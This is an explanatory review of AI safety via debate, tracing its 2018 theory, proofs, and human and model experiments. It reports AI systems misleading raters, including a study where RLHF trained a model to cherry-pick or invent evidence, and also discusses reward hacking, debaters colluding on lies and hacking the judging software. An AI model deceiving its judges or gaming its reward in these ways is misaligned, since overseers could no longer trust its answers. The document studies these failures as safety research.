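# AI safety via debate, from the 2018 theory to experiments without production use

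## The problem debate was meant to solve and how the game works

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems to answer questions that their supervisors cannot check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which of them won. Both systems learn from the verdict as their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since studied it with proofs, student debaters, language models and full training runs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such methods in production.

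### Training on ratings, and where it breaks

A language model starts out as a predictor of the next word in a text. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe for turning it into an assistant, developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote. They then show people pairs of the model's own answers and ask which is better, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. From these comparisons they fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer A to a prompt x a score r(x, A). The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

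P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

so equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of two points means that people pick A about 88 percent of the time. In the last stage the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the model toward high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

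The reward in that formula depends on what raters prefer, so it tracks truth only as far as they can recognize it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful.

Such failures are called reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by exploiting errors in its reward instead of doing the task. Even a reward model that is accurate on average offers limited protection, because training searches for the highest-scoring answers, and the reward model overrates some of them. The model being trained also begins to produce answers unlike any that the raters compared, and Liu and colleagues point out that past accuracy guarantees little for such answers.

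Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this in human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model fitted to public preference votes, and gave hired readers three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. After training, the readers approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the readers' acceptance of its answers rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. It had seven billion parameters, which is very small by present standards, and the readers lacked time rather than the ability to judge the answers. The experiment establishes the mechanism, but not how strong it is in current systems.

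Developers have two common ways to do without the human rater. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model as the rater. This is far cheaper, but the AI judge makes systematic errors, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. This is a problem because a company would naturally use its previous generation of model to judge the next. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program that checks the final answer or runs a set of tests, and the result is the reward. RLVR suits mathematics and coding, but it can't be used where no such check exists, as with a summary of a very long document, open-ended research, or a decision that trades one value against another.

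Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker supervisors give correct feedback to stronger AI systems. The definitions collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* show that the term's meaning has shifted slightly. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Debate mainly addresses the second problem.

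### The rules of the game

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving explained the intuition behind debate with an example from gymnastics. He is bad at flips but can recognize a graceful one, and for tasks like that a rating is enough. On harder tasks, an answer can look fine but have a hidden flaw that another system could point out. On still harder tasks, the criticism may itself be misleading, so the judge needs to hear the reply.

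The 2018 game turns this into five rules:

1. Both AI systems, the debaters, see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

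Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing." Both debaters can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself, as Go programs had recently done. The original rules don't require either debater to defend a falsehood, but many later experimenters assigned the right answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other, which makes the results easy to score.

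The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge cannot survey every destination but can compare these two, and Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so Bali looks better again. The debate continues until one debater can find nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is not a reason to stop, because it could have ended this debate too early twice, once before Alice mentioned the passport and once before Bob mentioned the expedited service.

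Each reply attacks the one before, so the debate follows a single path through the enormous tree of possible arguments, and the debaters never list everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. A debater who leaves the path loses. If Alice had answered Bali with "no, Hawaii," she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Irving and colleagues expect one path to be enough because strong opponents will steer toward the point that matters most. In the same way, an amateur who could not evaluate either of two opening moves in Go can still learn something about which was better from a single game between two masters.

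"AI safety via debate" rests on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues also hoped that ordinary training methods would find this strategy and stay near it, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. They backed the proposal with a theorem about idealized judges and debaters, but treated the central claim as an empirical question whose answer might vary between settings. They worried that people may believe whatever they already wanted to hear or fail to follow an argument built on concepts they lack, and that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. To the last worry, they replied that ordinary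 reinforcement learning can already teach systems to fool their reward.

Developers need the debate only during training. Once a model has learned that a false opening answer loses, a user can ask a question, take the first answer and stop after rule 2, so the finished product doesn't have to be slower than any other. Irving described more cautious options in the 2019 interview. The system could simulate a thousand debates before settling on an answer, or the user could judge a few debates to learn the reasons behind it. Irving favored this slower use for important questions, where a minute's delay matters little.

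Human judges are too expensive to decide every debate, so a model that predicts their verdicts would have to decide most of them. This works only if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Otherwise, Irving said, developers would face a bootstrapping problem, because they would have to align the judge before they could use it to align anything else. He considered it unresolved whether judging is easier.

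### How experimenters imitate a stronger AI

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, a baseline introduced by Michael and colleagues. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, with no opponent. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. They meant this setup as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one unreliable expert facing one non-expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy also resembles everyday chatbot use, since the user typically has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

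Comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it should. Consultants are assigned the correct answer only half the time, whereas a model trained by RLHF may well be right more often than that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this assignment probably makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who answers the question alone is a tougher baseline.

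Experimenters must also find debaters who are stronger than the judge. In 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters who know more than the judge rather than debaters who think better. In this setup, called an information gap, the debaters see a text or image that the judge cannot see. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long, from which the debaters could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. With a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are more able. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a capability gap in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments with lay people and weaker models as judges.

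The difference matters when interpreting a good result. A judge who has not read the story can do little better than guess, so almost any honest evidence helps, and genuine quotations provide facts that neither side can dispute. A judge facing a capability gap may have a fair chance of answering correctly without help. There may be no quotation that settles the question, and a persuasive falsehood can leave the judge worse off than no debate. Yet the capability gap is closer to the problem debate was meant to solve, because an AI system that surpasses people will presumably reason better than they do, as well as having read more.

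### Worst-case aims, and an unrelated technique

Typical-case safety methods aim to lower the rate of failure in models as companies ordinarily train them, while worst-case methods aim to hold even if a model is capable and trying to mislead its supervisors. Debate belongs to the worst-case tradition, though a company could also use it just to reward fewer wrong answers. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, compares one reason for worst-case assumptions to the practice of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Such an eavesdropper may be unlikely, but a scheme that is secure against one is also secure against weaker threats. How common failures are matters most when nothing is searching for them, because an opponent that searches can exploit the few gaps that remain. Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, explains in *My research methodology*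 that he prefers algorithms that should work even in extreme toy cases. He guesses at a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious failure.

AI researchers also use "debate" for a different method, multi-agent debate, in which several models, or several copies of one, discuss a question and revise or vote on their answers to try to improve the result. The models are already trained, the discussion doesn't change their weights, and no weaker judge has to choose between stronger debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) distinguish this work from their own and cite a finding that on reasoning tasks it does no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. That finding has little bearing on whether debate helps a weak judge give better rewards.

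### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs about debate concern idealized players. They can establish that honesty wins and show which assumptions about the judge and the debaters that conclusion needs. Testing whether real people meet those assumptions requires experiments with human judges, which are slow and costly and therefore small. The judges' prior beliefs matter a good deal in these experiments, so Carro and colleagues asked participants for their opinions before the debate to separate what they learned during it from what they already knew.

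With language models as judges, researchers can test thousands of questions and many pairings of judge and debater. Most of these experiments use existing models without training them further to debate, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that this is a proxy. The theory guarantees accurate verdicts only after training against the judge is complete, and a model that is just prompted to argue has had no chance to learn which arguments fool the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to training by testing whether debate helps a weak judge give better reward labels to a stronger model's answers than consultancy does, or than seeing the answer alone.

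Debate training, in which the judge's verdicts update the model's weights, directly tests whether debate reduces reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues ran theirs on mathematics in 2026 because they could withhold the answer key during training and use it to count the judge's mistakes. The tasks that most need debate have no answer key, so a success in mathematics may not carry over to them.

The evidence for whether debate is used in production is what laboratories publish about how they train the models they release. If a laboratory reports training a model with debate, that settles the question for that model. But companies disclose only part of what they do, so when a laboratory does not mention debate, an outsider cannot tell whether it never tried debate, tried it and dropped it, or uses it without saying so.

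## The 2018 theory and its first test

### From amplification to debate

Debate grew out of amplification, a proposal that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the same year. In amplification, a person who cannot answer a question breaks it into easier subquestions, a model answers those, and the person combines the results into an answer. The model then trains on that answer, which prepares it for harder questions.

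Irving told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he had worried about the efficiency of this process, because developers would prefer less safe methods if it wasted too much effort. He had also imagined a model that explains its answers, then a second model that explains the explanations, and could see no end to the series. The Go program AlphaGo led him to a solution. If the second model instead looks for flaws in the answer, and the next looks for flaws in that criticism, the series becomes a zero-sum game, and AlphaGo had shown that machine learning systems can play such games extremely well.

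The change also meant that the person no longer had to come up with the subquestions. Irving gave the example of a group of people assessing a job candidate. None of them wants to be racist, but they are all influenced by whether the name on the résumé sounds black or white. In amplification, they have to think of the subquestion "am I deciding this because of the name?" themselves, and they never do. In debate, a debater who can win by pointing out the bias has a reason to do so.

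### How far a limited judge can reach

To estimate how much a judge could gain from debaters, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program H that reads a statement q and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. The debaters may use unlimited computing power.

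Without any debaters, the judge computes H(q). The problems a program can solve this way form the class P. Irving and colleagues compared this case to supervised learning, in which a model learns to copy answers that people can already produce.

Now suppose that one AI system, Alice, may show the judge a piece of evidence x. The answer to the question is yes if

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

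The class NP consists of problems whose yes answers come with evidence that is quick to check, though it may be very hard to find. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300. The counterpart in machine learning is RLHF on a task that the rater can judge but not do.

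A slightly different question shows why a second debater helps. Suppose Alice claims that 300 is the size of the largest such group. Her list of 300 friends no longer settles the matter, because a larger group may exist somewhere else in the network. So a second system, Bob, gets a chance to produce one. Alice is right if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Here x is Alice's list of 300 people and y is any list of 301 that Bob might offer. H outputs 1 if everybody on Alice's list is friends with everybody else on it and Bob's list fails the same test. The judge still only has to check lists, because if a larger group of mutual friends exists, a sufficiently strong Bob will find it and win.

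Each further move in the debate adds another "there is" for Alice or another "for every" for Bob. With the usual symbols ∃ and ∀ for these phrases, a debate of n moves answers the question whether

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

For a fixed n, formulas like this define the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that starts with P, followed by NP. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is very large because a computer can reuse memory but not time. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as a description of its state stays short.

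The extra moves help only if the higher classes contain harder problems, as complexity theorists widely suspect. If P equaled NP, a polynomial-time judge could find Alice's evidence and Bob's rebuttals without their help, and debates of any fixed length would add nothing in principle. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in December 2026.

### The theorem and a worked example

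According to Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimally played debates of polynomial length always give the right answer.

The proof first uses a standard textbook result to turn any question q about a PSPACE problem into a formula of the kind above, with a polynomial number of moves, that is true exactly when the answer to q is yes. The formula also describes a game in which Alice has a reply to everything Bob can do if the formula is true, and Bob has a reply to everything Alice can do if it is false. So with H as the judge and both sides playing perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

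The argument depends mostly on the textbook result, which uses repeated halving. A memory of 100 bits can hold 2¹⁰⁰ different contents, about a 1 followed by 30 zeros, so a computation with a small memory may run far too long for anyone to check it step by step. Suppose Alice claims that such a computation ends in yes. She has to state what the memory contains halfway through. Bob then picks the half that he says is wrong, and Alice states the contents at the midpoint of that half. After roughly 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check directly.

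Irving and colleagues illustrated the method by counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split her total between the numbers from 0 to 7 and those from 8 to 15. If she correctly says that the lower half has four primes, she has to claim three for the upper half, which has only two. Bob disputes the upper half, and Alice has to split that claim again.

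| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number of primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 8–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 alone | 1 | 0 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime in a different half, but her two numbers must add up to her previous claim, so at least one of them is always false and Bob can pick that half each time. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

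The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. A debate about how many primes there are among all numbers of up to 100 bits needs 100 halvings, while the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cited needs on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion. The judge only does some addition and checks one number for primality.

In theory, amplification can solve the same problems as debate, because PSPACE can also be defined as the problems that break repeatedly into subproblems, to a polynomial depth. Irving and colleagues therefore expected the two methods to have similar abilities, though debate can sometimes reach an answer in fewer steps. If a judge can compare any two vacation destinations, a debate can find the best one in two moves, because Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if it exists. With amplification, a person would have to compare destinations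 in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, in a tree that deepens as the list grows.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The prime-counting debate takes little work to judge but can require a great deal of computation from the debaters. Alice needs the correct count for every range that Bob might dispute in order to defend a true total, and Bob has to know which half is wrong in order to refute a false one. Theorem 1 assumes that both have unlimited computing power and play optimally. A real debater might know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step. Researchers later studied this problem under the name "obfuscated arguments". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presented a protocol in which the side with the correct answer can win with limited computation.

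The theorem also requires a judge that never makes a mistake within its abilities. A mistake matters more in a debate than in a survey of opinions, because the verdict can depend on one small claim at the end of one line of argument. If the judge in the example believed that 15 was prime, Alice could place her extra prime there and win, however well the judge handled every other number. A mathematician applying the theorem can also choose H to suit the problem, but developers who want human judgment have to work with the people they can find.

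*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) points out that the earlier theory did not count how much of a debate's transcript the judge must examine. Even for a perfect judge, polynomial time could still mean more reading than any person could do.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They drew the narrower conclusion that, in principle, the judge's limits need not limit the system, which could become as capable as its model and training allowed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise described the link to PSPACE as a promising analogy. That reading seems right, since the theorem rules out only one reason why debate might fail.

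### The problems its inventors expected

The 2018 paper has a long section on how debate could fail, much of it about the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's best rebuttal may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues thought debate would work well above some level of judging ability, and that only experiments could show whether people were above it. If people were not, developers could try majority votes, better instructions, training for judges, or giving more weight to the judges who did best. If those measures failed, knowing which questions people judge badly would still help.

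Judges may also know too little about the subject. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma on page 1729. The debate narrows to one small inference, and the judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows from the statements both sides accept, without knowing what most of the words mean. Alice cannot then move on to another lemma, because she claimed to know where the *first* mistake was. The researchers expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

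A less obvious difficulty is evidence that is persuasive only when taken together. Bob can attack one item in Alice's summary, which works well if the items add up, as the prime counts do. It is less clear what happens if a conclusion depends on many weak clues, each of which matters more or less depending on the others, or on a kind of reasoning that people don't yet understand. "AI safety via debate" suggested that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if it was overstated, but noted that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

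Simulations with an element of chance cause trouble even for a perfect judge. The halving method works if each step determines the next, but if every step involves a random event, a dishonest Alice can choose the outcomes. She might claim that 100 coin flips all came up heads. A judge who checked any one flip alone would find it plausible, although the whole run is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, makes the theorem apply again. But Irving and colleagues doubted that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially for chaotic processes, and they left the problem open.

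Training could also go wrong. No theory guaranteed that self-play would settle on optimal play, and the authors described a cycle it might fall into. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither lies, they lose the skill of exposing lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Keeping old versions of the model as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The first AlphaGo needed this, but later versions did not. The authors also had no solid argument that debaters who play almost optimally would be almost honest, although almost optimal play is the most that a practical system could achieve.

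A model might also need more capacity to argue well for an answer than to know it, in which case debate would produce weaker systems and developers would be less likely to use it. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the paper that debaters also use more computation than a model trained to answer directly. But Irving and colleagues argued that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, so a strong model might do it anyway. They also thought people might accept some delay in exchange for answers that a system can explain.

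*AI safety via debate* considers rewarding both debaters for honesty, so that neither gains by the other's defeat, to ease the worry that debate trains systems to deceive. The paper suggests this would be worse, because nobody had a separate definition of honesty to put in the reward and the two systems could collude on a consistent set of lies. It favors keeping the game adversarial and the statements short. A debater would then probably need several statements to manipulate the judge, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. But the opponent might have no reason to do so if a debater could hack the software so that both sides always won.

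Irving and colleagues also said that debate was meant to provide a reward for complex goals, not to handle every kind of failure. Other methods would have to make the trained system robust to deliberately misleading inputs and to situations unlike those in its training.

### Two debaters and a handful of pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the debaters the whole image but let the judge, a small neural network, see only a few of its pixels.

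The researchers first trained the judge to name the digit from 4 or 6 pixels chosen at random from the digit itself, not the blank background. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with 6 pixels and 48.2 percent with 4. They then stopped training it and let two debaters choose the pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had seen 4 or 6. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the debater arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones. In the main version, both debaters named their digit before the first move, and the debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

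The debaters were search programs rather than trained models. They chose each move with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game and favors the moves that turn out well. They ran 10,000 such trials per move and used the judge to determine how each would end.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar commits in advance |
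|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Although the liar chose half of the pixels, the judge did much better than with random ones. Irving and colleagues suggested that this is because an image usually contains more convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. In one of their examples, the image shows a 5 and the liar argues for a 6 by tracing the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, which is blank in most 6s.

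Most of the gain depended on making the liar commit to a digit in advance. If the liar could switch, it won whenever the judge chose any wrong digit, so the honest debater had to rule out nine alternatives with two or three pixels. Once the liar had committed, the honest debater had only one alternative to rule out and could choose its pixels to do that. Debate is supposed to work this way in theory, with each claim narrowing what the two sides can argue about next.

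In the committed version, the judge compared two digits instead of ten, but the liar had nine chances to win each image. The experimenters played a separate contest for each possible lie, and the liar got credit for the image if any of them succeeded. Because the search was noisy, a lie could succeed by luck, so they averaged three games for each lie. Without this averaging, the honest side still won 87.7 percent of the time with 6 pixels and 83.8 percent with 4.

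With 4 pixels and no advance commitment, the honest debater won 68.4 percent of games when it moved second and 51.0 percent when it moved first. Advance commitment reduced this gap to about three points.

The rules helped some lies more than others. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but in the debates, successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could easily pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. "AI safety via debate" suggests that this happened because debaters could reveal only parts of the digit. The natural evidence that a 5 is not an 8 is the blank space where an 8 would have a line, and the rules did not let debaters show it. In a debate with words, a limit on what debaters can prove to the judge could favor certain lies in the same way.

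The experimenters sensibly kept the judge fixed, because training it on the correct digits during the debates would have used the knowledge that debate is supposed to do without. But a small network that reads pixels has no prior convictions and cannot lose track of an argument, so the result has little bearing on the worries about human judges. The debaters also did not have to learn anything, because they searched for good moves on each test image with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore could not show whether self-play stabilizes, whether trained debaters can handle new questions, or whether a system free to choose its answer learns to choose the true one. It did show that honest play had the advantage when both sides searched hard against this particular judge. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík went further in 2019 and used debate to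 train an image classifier.

### Cat or dog

The authors also built a website on which people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. The debaters can say whatever they like and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the image, but each can reveal only one real pixel during the game. Claims about unrevealed pixels can still count as evidence. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he has in effect accepted her claim.

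In the paper's example, the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says that a small rectangle contains the center of its green eye. Bob, who is arguing that it shows a dog, explains the green by saying that the dog is playing in grass and the rectangle shows a blade of it. Alice answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent more details, each consistent with everything already said. Eventually they disagree about a pixel he can't plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it.

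Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI and found that the honest player tended to win, but they reported no win rates. They also usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie on the spot. Honesty's advantage therefore comes partly from limits on human imagination that a capable AI system might not share. Revealing a single pixel is also more useful for settling what is in the photograph than how to interpret it. If the debaters agree that a patch is dark but disagree about whether it is a nose or a shadow, revealing it doesn't help the judge much.

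"AI safety via debate" left formal experiments with human players to later work. Its authors acknowledged that a skeptic could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would persuade people to give up a mistaken moral view. They suggested testing this on questions where people tend to be biased when judging alone, and measuring whether the bias changes as the debate gets longer.

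## Experiments with human debaters and human judges

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began the human experiments that the 2018 paper had left for later. Its main researchers were Beth Barnes, Long Ouyang and two of debate's inventors, Christiano and Irving. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that human experts could stand in for AI systems that did not exist yet. If a company pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, it encourages lazy and incorrect answers. Rules that rewarded the physicist for honesty might also work as a training reward for an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics. If nobody could find such rules, it would probably also be difficult to train these systems on open-ended tasks.

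### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

The team first planned a conventional experiment in which debaters would exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters and crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts. The researchers would compare the verdicts with the answers people gave with no help and the answers they gave after reading a single explanation, which might support the right answer or a wrong one. They gave this plan up. The crowd workers rushed, and the debates still didn't work reliably with better judges who could question the debaters, even when a very smart and motivated judge spent about an hour on one.

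The team instead aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide, and for everyone involved to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. Checking results against this target was also much faster than a statistical comparison, so the team could change the rules and try again.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest. The other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. The team wanted questions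 that the debaters understood deeply but that still confused smart judges, and it learned to avoid some kinds. A puzzle about slinkies failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could convincingly explain the result, even though videos showed it.

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid the point. During a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen with uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "the density varying" meant, and changed the subject with a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer, and in many debates both sides came to repeat the best parts of their arguments.

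Dishonest debaters could also control the framing by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. Judges did worse when the honest debater could only attack such an argument than when they had a constructive argument of their own to present. So the team had both sides write their arguments at the same time and then object to each other's.

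To stop the evasion, Barnes and colleagues introduced recursion, in which each round concerns one disputed claim from the round before. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and lists objections to the other side's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. As in the prime-counting example, the judge only has to rule on a narrow claim at the end.

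### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Recursion also exposed the ambiguity of short claims, since a claim that fits into 250 characters usually has more than one reasonable meaning. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but nothing spills because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, the total displaced does not increase, though an increase would make the water spill over. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning the latest objection did not refute. The honest debater did not have enough space to explain the switch to a judge who knew little physics, and explaining it did not work reliably. The judge could not just punish vagueness, because the honest debater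 also had to be vague to stay within the limit.

The team's solution was cross-examination. At any point, a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier moment in the debate, for example just after the opponent wrote the iceberg claim. The copy does not know what happened later in the debate, and copies cannot communicate with one another. The honest debater asks whether the displacement refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If the copies usually answer "the ice alone," the honest debater attacks the step from there to the spilling water. If they usually answer "both," the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the copies contradict each other, the honest debater can show the judge the inconsistency. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

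Cross-examination also strengthens the theory. The halving method fails if the computer's memory is larger than the whole transcript, because Alice can then describe the midpoint only loosely and Bob cannot show which half contains the mistake. Cross-examination lets him ask copies of Alice about single bits. The team proved that this extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which the evidence for a yes answer can be exponentially long.

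Nobody can copy a human debater, so the experimenters relied on good faith. If a debater's answer seemed to depend on what had happened since the earlier round, the two sides went back to that round, corrected the answer and continued from there. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that asking questions of saved copies had helped make debate feel much more promising. She also thought the dismal record of political debate was weak evidence against the method, because people have hardly tried to design debates that favor the truth.

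Barnes and colleagues described cross-examination as promising in several practical cases, but gave no accuracy figures for their final rules. They also suspected that cross-examination would be unstable in training, since it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to the opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. They then encountered the problem of obfuscated arguments, which recursion and cross-examination did not solve.

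### Reading questions with the story in view

A group at New York University ran the statistical comparison that OpenAI had dropped, this time with reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question, in at most 500 characters and with up to three supporting quotations. They collected 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had argued for, 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

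The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had 90 seconds per question, enough to search the story but not to read it through. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments for both answers. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and people who had read the whole story considered it the most tempting alternative. On these questions, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the quotations, and 71.7 percent with the quotations and the arguments. The order was similar for the remaining questions. Overall, the quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments produced no measurable further improvement.

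In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers who replied said they had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments. This did not make them noticeably more or less accurate. Sam Bowman, one of the researchers, explained online that one of the two arguments was usually quite misleading, and that readers could not reliably tell which one it was within the time limit. He added that readers with no arguments and no time limit get about 90 percent of the questions right.

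This experiment had no rebuttals, which the researchers acknowledged are the main part of debate, so they ran a second experiment that included them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had professional writers respond to the existing arguments. They hired 32 judges for a pilot, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges decided after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain.

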